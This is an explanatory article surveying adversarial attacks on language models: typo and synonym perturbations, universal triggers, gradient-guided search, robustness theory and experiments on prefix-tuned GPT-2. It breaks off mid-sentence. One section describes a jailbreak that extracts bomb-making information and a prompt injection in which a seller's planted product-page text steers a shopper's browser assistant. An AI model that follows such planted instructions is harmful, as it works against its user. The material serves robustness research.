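# Adversarial examples and capable language models: do small input changes still cause errors?

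## What an adversarial example is for a language model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer is still the same. Researchers call the change a perturbation. Spammers have done this since before chatbots existed, misspelling words so that a filter lets their message through but the recipient can still read it.

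*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives an example involving a sentiment classifier, a model that labels a text positive or negative. The classifier should have labeled a film review containing the phrase "relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" as positive. Dropping one letter, so that "downbeat" became "dwnbeat", made it label the review negative. The researchers also showed people 50 reviews that such edits had caused a classifier to mislabel. People still identified the correct sentiment in 48 of them, compared with 49 of 50 unedited reviews.

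### Kinds of perturbation

Adding, dropping, swapping or replacing a letter is a character-level perturbation. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) changed the last letter of "mood" to a capital P in a news item about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, the South African township. Their classifier labeled the original item as world news with 57% confidence and the altered one as science and technology with 95% confidence.

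A word-level perturbation usually replaces a word with a near-synonym. In the same paper, a negative review calls *Enigma* "a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Replacing "good" with "terrific" alone made the classifier label the review positive.

Word replacements are the hardest case for the definition, because they can easily change the meaning by accident. If "good" is replaced with "bad", the model should change its answer. *HotFlip* therefore allowed a swap only if the two words had similar vectors (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a model) and were the same part of speech, and it did not replace small function words. Under those rules, *HotFlip* could produce only 41 examples with one or two swaps, from 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) similarly requires, in principle, that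 people still give the altered text its original label, find that it means the same, and find it fluent. Its automatic attack nevertheless reduced the accuracy of almost every model it targeted to below 10% while changing fewer than a fifth of the words.

Researchers disagree about how many such attacks preserve the text's meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people rate individual substitutions made by four word-replacement methods for attacking BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. From those ratings, they estimated that between 96% and 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning. If that is right, much of BERT's apparent fragility came from attacks that changed what the text meant. The evidence that character edits preserve meaning is stronger. Ebrahimi and colleagues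 tested theirs on crowd workers, whose median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Sentence-level perturbations add or reword whole sentences. In 2017 work that Pruthi and colleagues describe, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test. Suppose a passage gives the year a bridge opened, and the attacker adds a sentence about the opening of a different bridge. When asked when the first bridge opened, the model may now pick the wrong year, even though the answer is still in the text.

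Those changes are all tailored to one input. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked instead for a fixed phrase that would cause errors in any input they added it to. Adding three unrelated words to the front of every positive film review cut a classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word cut it to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%. Once someone has found such a phrase, others can use it without any skill or access to the model's workings.

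The last kind of perturbation alters the pixels of an image. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes, He and colleagues, 2023), a survey of security problems with large language models (LLMs), traces the term "adversarial example" to a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and his co-authors. They found that pixel changes too faint for a person to see could make an image classifier give the wrong label. Language models that accept images can be attacked in the same way. Images also suit an attacker better than text does because they form a continuous domain, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out. An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter but can't make a similarly slight change to a letter.

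### Why one letter can change several tokens

Most language models work on tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Each token has a number in a fixed list, the vocabulary, and the model uses the number to look up the token's vector. The best-known way to build a vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the list reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare words stay in pieces. The resulting vocabulary depends on the sample. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, note that a tokenizer built on web pages full of typos is more likely to have a token for "teh" than one built on edited prose.

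A misspelling turns a common word into a rare string, which the tokenizer splits into pieces. For GPT-4o, "doctor" is a single token, but "doctro" is two, "doct" and "ro". Llama 3.2 needs three for the misspelling: "do", "ct" and "ro". *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "development", which is normally one token. Without the "p", it becomes "de", "vel" and "oment". With a stray "f" in the middle, it becomes "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment", so the model starts from four vectors with no obvious connection to development.

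Models can partly recover a word that has been broken into pieces. Kaplan and colleagues studied the version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, that has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They took the model's internal state at the last piece of a broken-up word and checked which vocabulary entry was closest to it. When they split a correctly spelled word into arbitrary pieces, the closest entry was the original word more than 80% of the time at the best layer. When the word contained a typo, the figure was about 40%. Llama 3 did better than Llama 2. The test is strict, since a model might represent a word's general meaning even if the closest entry is a different word, but the gap suggests that a typo does harm beyond splitting the word.

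*TokSuite* gives another reason to think so. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers. One processed text as single bytes, so its input for "doctro" was the same as for "doctor" except that two adjacent bytes were swapped. That model lost 6% of its accuracy on ordinary English misspellings, against an average of 14% for the fourteen. On typos like "doctro" it lost 17%, against an average of 15%. The English test had only 40 base questions, so small differences mean little, but processing single bytes clearly did not stop typos from causing errors.

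### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. This greatly reduces the computation needed to find a damaging change. A text of 100 characters, with 70 symbols to choose from, allows 6,900 different single-character replacements, and testing each one directly would mean running the model 6,900 times. *HotFlip* avoids this by using the gradient, which estimates how much the model's error would grow if a given part of the input changed. It needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model to rank all the replacements. It then keeps the most promising few and adds further changes to them.

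In a black-box attack, the attacker can send inputs and see the outputs but knows nothing else. NIST considers these attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary customers use. In what NIST calls a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. In an adaptive attack, which NIST counts as a kind of white-box attack, the attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the search to get round it. Testing a defence only against older attacks that were designed without knowledge of it is not a serious test.

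An attacker without white-box access can also build the attack on a different model, called the surrogate, and then use it on the target. If the attack works there too, it is said to transfer. Wallace and colleagues tested transfer on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used two models to find single words to put in front of the second sentence, then tested the words on a third model that had not been used in the search. On pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first, the third model's accuracy dropped from about 91% to 1% or less. Some of the words were negations, which arguably do change what the sentence claims, but an unrelated noun reduced accuracy by practically the same amount.

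### Measuring success

Studies of attacks report three numbers, and it is easy to confuse them. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched inputs that a model gets right. Accuracy under attack is the share that it gets right once the attacker has done their work. The attack success rate is usually the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones:

attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) ÷ clean accuracy

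In Pruthi and colleagues' tests, BERT labelled 90.3% of unaltered film reviews correctly, or 903 in every 1,000. When the attacker could change one well-chosen character in each review, BERT labelled 458 correctly. The attack therefore turned 445 of the 903 correct answers into errors, a success rate of about 49%. With two characters changed per review, accuracy fell to 24.6% and the success rate rose to about 73%.

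A model's accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to how easily it can be attacked. An older type of classifier in the same study, whose vocabulary held only whole words, scored 79.2% on unaltered reviews and 58.6% after a one-character attack, a success rate of 26%. BERT was more accurate on ordinary text but easier to attack. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of different inputs an attacker can produce. A whole-word model treats nearly every misspelling as the same "unknown" symbol, whereas BERT, which works on pieces of words, receives a different input for each one. Clean accuracy was also a poor guide in *HotFlip*, where adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs together with their correct answers) lowered the classifier's error on clean text only slightly, from 8.27% to 7.65%, but reduced the attack success rate from 98% to 69%.

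### Unfamiliar inputs, accidents and searches

Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source than the training data, as when a classifier trained on film reviews is given reviews of kettles. Nobody has altered these inputs to attack the model, and each has its own correct answer.

Undirected changes are made at random or by a fixed rule, without checking how the model responds. Ordinary typing mistakes are an example. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) studied how BERT handles such mistakes and found that typos do more damage in informative words than elsewhere. Ordinary typing mistakes fall on those words only occasionally.

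A search attack deliberately looks for errors by trying many perturbations and keeping the ones that push the model towards a mistake. Suppose a review allows 500 different one-letter edits, and five of them flip the label. A random edit will cause an error one time in a hundred, but an attacker who can try all 500 will always find one that does. The model's average-case robustness on that review is 99%, because it is right on 99% of the allowed edits. It has no worst-case robustness, which would require it to be right on all of them. Which measure matters depends on whether anyone is trying to make the model fail.

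Worst-case robustness is also harder to establish. Pruthi and colleagues tried every one-character edit their rules allowed, so 45.8% is the lowest accuracy possible under those rules. For two-character changes, they kept the most promising first edit and searched only for a second, so a more thorough search might have lowered accuracy below 24.6%. When a partial search finds no damaging change, one may still exist.

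### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Two other attacks on language models are also often called "adversarial". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023) illustrate both with short scenarios in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*. In one, a user jailbreaks a model by manipulating a prompt until the model gives out bomb-making information that it was trained to withhold. In another, a dishonest seller carries out a prompt injection by planting text in a product page so that the assistant built into a shopper's web browser becomes more likely to recommend the product.

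A perturbation changes neither the task nor its correct answer. A jailbreak reframes the request, and an injection adds a request that the user never made. The failures therefore differ. A model that labels the "dwnbeat" review negative has misread it, while the shopping assistant may have read the seller's text correctly but was wrong to act on it.

For this reason, evidence about one kind of attack is weak evidence about another. A model that is never misled by typos could still obey the seller. Better reading might even help the seller, whose instructions work only if the model understands them. A model could also refuse every harmful request and still mislabel misspelled reviews. The numbers aren't comparable either, because "attack success rate" in a jailbreak study normally means the share of forbidden requests that the model fulfilled, and there is no accuracy on unaltered inputs to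 compare it with.

The same technique can find inputs that make a model misread text and inputs that make it produce harmful text. Wallace and colleagues used one search method both to flip a model's labels for film reviews and to find a phrase that made GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, produce racist text. The phrase also worked on a version of GPT-2 about three times the size of the one they had searched on. A model might well resist one kind of input and not the other.

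### The question about capable models

Most of the attacks described so far date from 2017 to 2021 and targeted models that are small by today's standards. In 2023, Mozes and colleagues set out to assess whether adversarial examples were still relevant "in light of increasingly capable language models". There was reason to doubt that they were, because newer models did far better across language tasks and critics had complained that most research on adversarial examples dealt with abstract and unrealistic scenarios.

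Mozes and colleagues list recent experiments in which attacks still worked, some against ChatGPT, so they are not arguing that capable models are safe. They then discuss jailbreaks and prompt injections, which they describe as newer and needing far more human effort. They also note that researchers had paid comparatively little attention to what these weaknesses mean for practical applications.

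## Why better generalisation might bring robustness, and why it might not

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that people who work on AI safety have often assumed that adversarial examples will disappear as models become more capable. They reason that a system that matches people at a task has probably learned to represent the task at least as well as people do, so it should be no easier to fool. FAR.AI doubts this argument, but some published research supports each step of it.

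### The case for optimism

Language models are trained on web text, which is full of typos. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, point out that a model may therefore have encountered many misspellings before being tested on them. The same goes for paraphrases, since people online word the same thing in many ways. They tested nine models on spelling mistakes, most of them taken from Wikipedia's edit history, and accuracy fell by only 2.3 to 4.3 percentage points on average. Google's mT5 models lost the least, which the researchers attribute mainly to the amount of text they were trained on. The effect of size was less clear. The largest mT5, with 13 billion parameters, lost 2.27 points and the smallest, with 300 million, lost 2.47, but the three in between lost more than either. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language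 Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found a more regular pattern in newer model families, where larger versions lost a smaller share of their performance to typos.

Larger models may also depend less on shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right label in the training data without being the reason for it. If most reviews that mention a certain director happen to be positive, a classifier can score well by looking for the name, and anyone can fool it by adding the name to a negative review. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) trained models on data with planted shortcuts and found that Meta's Llama models resisted them better than smaller language models did. The Llama models were still affected, though, and on one set of reviews where the planted shortcut was writing style, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version.

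This is the weakest part of the case. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) found that larger models were more likely, not less, to exploit shortcuts in a prompt's examples, and could pick up a shortcut that appeared only once. Getting better at spotting patterns also makes a model better at spotting misleading ones. Reasoning seems to help somewhat. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that shortcuts affected models less when the prompt asked them to work through the problem step by step, but the models still used them.

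The link between accuracy on familiar inputs and accuracy on unfamiliar ones is much better established. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 image models, each on images from the source it was trained on and on images from a different source. For instance, models trained to identify animals in photos from one set of wildlife cameras were also tested on photos from other cameras. For most pairs of datasets, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line once the axes were rescaled. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, and a later re-creation of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation across 1,060 models. Training a model for longer or on more data, or changing its design, moved it along the line but rarely off it. In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) thought the same relationship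 explained why OpenAI's newer language models did well on unfamiliar product reviews.

The last step in the argument is that fewer errors on unfamiliar inputs should make attacks harder. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial errors are ordinary errors found by deliberate search. If an image classifier mislabels some copies of a photo with random noise added, there is a region of misclassified images somewhere near that photo, and an attack finds the nearest point in it. On this view, if the classifier makes fewer errors on noisy images, an attacker should have to change the photo more to cause an error. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy images, and that training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to attacks. Several published defences that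 other researchers had already broken also failed to improve accuracy on noisy images.

Broad training reduces errors on typical variants of an input, and better performance on familiar inputs carries over to unfamiliar ones. An attacker can use only the errors that remain, but for the model to be robust, those errors must also be so rare that a search cannot find one.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

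Two formulas show how demanding that is. Wang and colleagues give both as goals for training, and they come down to two ways of adding up a model's mistakes:

average risk = mean over sources e of [ mean over (x, y) from e of ℓ(f(x), y) ]

worst-case risk = mean over (x, y) of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct answer and f(x) is the model's answer. The loss ℓ measures how bad a mistake is. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the average, e runs over the possible sources of inputs, such as film reviews, kettle reviews and hotel reviews. In the worst case, δ is the perturbation and ε is the largest size allowed. For text, a list of permitted edits replaces the maximum size.

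Average risk weights each error by how often it occurs, while worst-case risk counts any error in full, however rare. If a model gets exactly one of a review's 10,000 permitted variants wrong, its average risk over them is 0.0001 and its worst-case risk is 1.

A low average risk puts some limit on the worst case if the average covers the same variants that the attacker can use. With N equally likely variants, the worst-case risk is at most N times the average risk. But N is usually very large. The 100-character text with 6,900 possible one-character replacements has about 23.6 million two-character ones, so an average risk of one in a million puts no limit on the worst case when the attacker can replace two characters. If the average comes from hotel reviews that nobody has tampered with, it need not include any of the attacker's variants, so it also sets no limit.

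### A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs

The difference between random and chosen changes is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score and outputs "yes" if the score is above zero. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, one for each pixel of a 100 by 100 grey image, and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, so the weight vector has length 1. One image gets a score of 0.5, so the classifier outputs "yes" with a margin of 0.5.

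If a perturbation of length 1 points in a random direction, some of its 10,000 components raise the score, others lower it, and they nearly cancel out. The score typically shifts by 1/√10,000, or 0.01, which is a fiftieth of the margin. The chance that such a perturbation flips the answer is less than one in 10^500.

An attacker who knows the weights can instead subtract 0.01 from every pixel with a positive weight and add 0.01 to every pixel with a negative one. This perturbation also has length 1, but every change lowers the score, and together they take it from 0.5 to −0.5. Testing the classifier with random noise of this length would not have revealed the problem.

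The advantage of choosing the direction over using random noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs, here a factor of 100. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) worked through a similar case with 2,500 inputs, where noise had to be at least 15 times as large as the adversarial perturbation to cause errors even 1% of the time. Partial control also gives an attacker an advantage. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proved that an attacker limited to m random directions out of d needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as large as one with full control. With control of 1% of the directions, the perturbation must be about 10 times as large, compared with roughly 100 times for pure noise.

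### Ten thousand variants of one text

An attacker can't change every letter of a text by a hundredth, so the linear example doesn't apply directly to text. There, the attacker's advantage comes from making many attempts.

Suppose that a model fails on one variant in 10,000 and that each variant fails or succeeds independently of the others. The chance that 10,000 variants include at least one failure is

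1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

If a better model fails on only one variant in a million, an attacker limited to 10,000 variants has only about a 1% chance of having one that causes an error. But if the attacker can use all 23.6 million two-character replacements, at least one is still practically certain to cause an error.

Real errors are probably not independent. If one misspelling of "downbeat" misleads a model, other misspellings of it probably will too, so failures cluster in some texts. If the variants of a text either all fail or all succeed, only one text in 10,000 is vulnerable. If exactly one variant of each text fails, every text is vulnerable. The same average failure rate is therefore compatible with a worst-case risk anywhere from 0.01% to 100%, and only a search for failures can show where a model falls in that range.

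Having a failure available is also not the same as finding it cheaply, although gradients spare a white-box attacker from trying variants blindly.

### How rare errors would have to be

Ford and colleagues offer a way to put numbers on the optimistic argument. For a linear classifier, the distance from a clean image to the nearest error depends only on how often the classifier fails in random noise:

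distance to nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, μ is the error rate in that noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Take σ = 0.1 and images the size of CIFAR-10's, which consist of 3,072 numbers. A typical noisy copy then lies at a distance of 5.54 from the original. Ford and colleagues worked out the result for a 1% error rate, and the same formula gives the rest:

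| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.48 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.60 |

Making the classifier ten million times more reliable in noise moves the nearest error only about 2.6 times further away, which is still nine times closer than a typical noisy copy. Neural networks are not linear, but the formula was close for most of the images that Ford and colleagues tested on them. They also cite a theorem that, for any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies lie no further from an error than the distance the formula gives.

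The work of Ford and colleagues therefore supports part of the optimistic argument, because fewer ordinary errors do mean more distant adversarial ones. But the distance grows so slowly that even a model with excellent average performance still has errors close to ordinary inputs, which undercuts the argument's conclusion. They conclude that a model will not be secure against attackers until it is perfectly robust to ordinary corruptions. Robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions also do not always improve together. Adversarial training lowered one classifier's accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 85% to about 55%.

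Adversarial errors are also probably not all ordinary errors. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) built an artificial image task in which they knew the exact boundaries between classes. With practically unlimited training data, the ordinary errors were mostly borderline cases that people would find hard too. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only perturbed images that the task itself could have produced, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest were again mostly borderline. This suggests that good generalisation may prevent many adversarial errors if attackers are limited to natural-looking inputs. Those would arguably include a review with a misspelled word, but not a string of random symbols.

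Attacks also break the assumption behind the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found. To explain the lines, they analysed a simple model in which each class is a cloud of points and the new data source shifts the clouds in a random direction. They proved that the accuracies of linear classifiers then stay close to a line, with a deviation that shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions. As in the linear example, this is because a random direction barely affects the score. The proof requires the direction to be independent of the classifiers, so the relationship can break down if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. The lines sometimes fail even without an adversary. In one task using images of breast cancer tissue, models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides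 from a new hospital.

FAR.AI's main counterexample comes from the board game Go. Its researchers trained a program to attack the Go program KataGo, and used less than 14% of the computation that had gone into training KataGo. The attacker won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. This is strong evidence that a system can be superhuman on average and terrible in the worst case. It is weaker evidence about adversarial examples, because the attacker chose moves that steered the game into unusual positions, rather than slightly altering an input whose answer stays the same. The FAR.AI essay also grants that greater capability often improves robustness. It gives a 35% probability that nobody ever solves the problem, where "solved" means that attackers cannot practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

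### Patterns that predict well but break easily

The optimistic argument assumes that a model which generalises well has learned roughly what people have learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, challenge that assumption. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a photo looks. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it goes with the label on average:

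mean of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if that remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input:

mean of [ minimum over permitted δ of y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that meets only the first condition is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, so the model will learn non-robust features along with robust ones.

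To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they changed the pixels of a dog photo very slightly, so that an existing classifier called it a cat, and then labeled the photo "cat". They altered and relabeled the other photos in the same way and trained a new classifier on the result. The new classifier correctly labeled 63.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photos, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It could only have learned to do this from the faint patterns that the attack had added.

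A little visible information might have leaked into that test, because the researchers had chosen the wrong labels at random. In a stricter version, they gave every photo in a class the same wrong label. A classifier that relied on visible shapes would then learn to call dogs cats, and would fail on real photos. The trained classifier still labelled 43.7% of real photos correctly.

Attacks transfer partly because different models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that manipulates those patterns in one model often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs and found that the designs that learned most from the strangely labeled photos were the easiest to fool with attacks built on the original classifier.

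If Ilyas and colleagues are right, better generalisation can come partly from the patterns that attackers exploit. More data of the same kind won't remove these patterns, because they do predict the labels. Something has to discourage the model from using them, as adversarial training does. This can reduce accuracy, although Ilyas and colleagues also describe a case where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but ordinary training doesn't find it.

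Others have disputed how much the theory covers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns deserve to be called features, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one model's particular weights and use no predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such bugs, and cite an earlier researcher who had constructed examples of them. The distinction matters for capable models because better training might well remove blind spots that do nothing for accuracy, but there is no reason to expect it to remove patterns that improve accuracy.

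These experiments all used images, where an attack can spread a faint pattern over thousands of pixels. Text has less room to hide such a pattern. The closest equivalent is a shortcut word, which predicts the label in ordinary reviews but misleads the model when an attacker puts it where it doesn't belong.

### Robustness may require enormous models

A different theory is kinder to the optimists. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change for each unit of change in the input. A model with a small L cannot be thrown off by a small perturbation. For n training examples with d dimensions each, and a model with p parameters, they proved that, leaving aside logarithmic factors,

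L ≥ c × √(nd/p)

where c depends on how closely the model fits the data. Merely fitting n examples takes about n parameters. With that many, L must be at least of order √d, or around 100 when there are 10,000 inputs. To bring L down to a constant, the model needs about n × d parameters, 10,000 times as many.

The proof uses a property of high-dimensional space called isoperimetry. If the inputs are spread out like points on a sphere, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. The probability that any one smooth function matches n noisy labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family of models with p parameters contains roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably from one another, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

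Bubeck and Sellke compared this law with earlier experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Networks in those experiments became robust with somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million parameters, while the law predicts at least 1 to 10 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photos, they estimated that a robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks already trained for robustness had between 100 million and 1 billion, so they suggested that existing image models might simply be too small to be robust. They called the comparison "highly speculative", mainly because it relies on a guess about how many dimensions the images effectively have.

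The law gives a minimum size for robustness, but whether a model above that size is robust also depends on its design. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) proved that one simplified kind of network, in which only the last layer learns, is not robust at any size. Another kind, a mathematical approximation of very wide networks, can become robust as soon as it reaches the minimum size.

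The exact trade-off also depends on the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption about how the inputs are spread out and proves only L ≥ √(n/p), up to a constant, without the factor d. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work has extended such laws from squared error to common classifier losses.

The law may not apply to language models. It concerns models that fit their training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, which means memorising some of the noise. The 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM that Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested was trained on 350 billion tokens, or 50 per parameter, so it almost certainly has not memorised its data in this sense. Smoothness also helps less with text. It limits how fast the output changes as the input changes, which gives little protection when one typo changes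 several tokens at once and moves the input a long way.

### A theorem about learning from examples

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the optimists their most direct theoretical support. It studies in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Each task has a hidden rule, a list of d numbers β. An example pairs a random input x with the answer y = x·β plus some noise. The prompt contains N such pairs, and the model has to predict the answer for a new input.

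The adversary can change the distribution that the hidden rules come from, moving it by a distance of up to ρ. Zhang and colleagues proved this bound on the model's error under the worst such move:

worst-case risk ≤ ordinary risk + C₁ × ρ × √(d/m) + C₂ × ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

Here m stands for the model's capacity. It is the width of the model's attention heads, the components that relate one part of a prompt to another. Increasing m shrinks the second term, so the amount of change the model is guaranteed to tolerate grows with √m, and doubling that amount takes four times the capacity. Adding more examples to the prompt also increases the amount.

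The theorem holds for a very simple model with one layer and a linear form of attention that commercial models do not use. The model is already optimal for rules drawn from a bell curve. The proof assistant Lean has checked the derivation, taking certain standard results as given. But the link between capacity and robustness, which gives the paper its title, is largely assumed. The proof cites a lemma for the factor √(d/m), but that lemma bounds the model's sensitivity in terms of the examples and the noise, and does not contain m. The appendix introduces the factor under "scaling assumptions".

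The theorem is also mostly about out-of-distribution generalisation, which is a different threat from adversarial examples. Changing the hidden rule changes the correct answers, whereas a typo does not. The adversary picks the worst distribution of tasks, but the formula averages over the tasks in that distribution rather than using only the worst one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real models with between 0.1 and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They gave each model a few labeled examples in its prompt, flipped some of the labels, and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which its accuracy stayed above 70%. Among the instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, tested on sorting texts into safe and unsafe, the results were:

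| Parameters | Share tolerated, 4 examples | Share tolerated, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 billion | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Tolerance rises up to 3 billion parameters and then falls. With eight examples, the largest model tolerates only slightly more than the smallest. Zhang and colleagues explain the drop by noting that the 3-billion model has more layers than the 7-billion one, while their attention heads are equally wide. Yet in the Cerebras-GPT family, a model with 24 layers tolerated less than one with 12. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia also tolerated less than the 1.4-billion one. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) likewise found no consistent benefit from size alone in models without explicit safety training.

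The 70% threshold makes the results harder to interpret. A model that scores 98% with correct labels can lose 28 points before it falls below the threshold, while one that scores 74% can lose only 4, so the first will look more robust even if flipped labels harm both equally. A model that starts below 70% fails automatically. Across the 21 models, tolerance and accuracy with correct labels had a correlation of 0.90, which is roughly what this effect would produce. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect accounts for part of the gain from the smallest Qwen model to the next. A model can also score well by ignoring the examples and relying on what it already knows, which they suspect happened in a second test, on film reviews. Their attack also changed only the labels in the examples, not the text that the model had to classify, so even a perfect score would not show that the model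 can handle misspellings such as "dwnbeat".

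## The experiments of 2022 and 2023

A review by Mozes and colleagues in August 2023 cited studies of three ways of using a large language model: training a small add-on for a task, asking the model directly, and giving it worked examples in the prompt. In each case, adversarial inputs caused many errors. But the models ranged from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to the ChatGPT of early 2023, and the researchers tailored only some of the attacks to the model they were testing.

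### GPT-2 with a trained prefix

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, so each task needs its own full copy of the model. Prefix-tuning avoids this by leaving the weights unchanged. It puts a few artificial tokens before every input and trains only the vectors that represent them. Because these tokens don't correspond to words, training can give their vectors whatever values work best, with separate values for each layer of the model. GPT-2 computes each position in a text from the positions before it, so the prefix influences everything that follows.

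In *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, Yang and Liu (2022) trained ten-token prefixes for GPT-2-medium, a model with 345 million parameters. Each prefix took up about 2 megabytes, compared with 725 megabytes for a fine-tuned copy of the model. One prefix was for labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using the standard SST-2 dataset. The others were for sorting news items into four topics and judging how two sentences relate.

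They then attacked the prefix-tuned models in five ways:

- PWWS replaces words with synonyms, using the model's output scores to choose them.
- TextBugger misspells or replaces important words, which it finds with gradients.
- The universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues put the same three words in front of every input of a class.
- VIPER replaces letters with characters that look similar.
- SCPN paraphrases the whole sentence.

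Yang and Liu call VIPER and SCPN "blind", because the model's responses do not guide the edits.

Accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.48% to between 1.92% and 31.58%. Guessing would score 50%, so the attacks were pushing the model towards the wrong label rather than just making its answers random. For example, the model labelled "one from the heart" positive but "One from te hart" negative. Accuracy fell less on the news items, from 86.42% to between 24.55% and 52.20%.

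VIPER did the most damage on SST-2 even though it was blind. A likely reason is that a lookalike character, such as an accented letter, makes the tokenizer break up a word just as a misspelling does.

Prefix-tuning caused only some of the errors. When Yang and Liu fine-tuned all of GPT-2-medium's weights instead, accuracy under the same attacks was still only 4.61% to 30.15%. Full fine-tuning helped most against the universal triggers, where accuracy was 23.89%, compared with 5.05% for prefix-tuning.

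### Repairing the model's internal state

Yang and Liu also proposed a defence that changes neither the model nor the trained prefix. It assumes that an attacked text pushes the model into an internal state unlike the ones that normally accompany correct answers, and it tries to push the state back. It has three steps:

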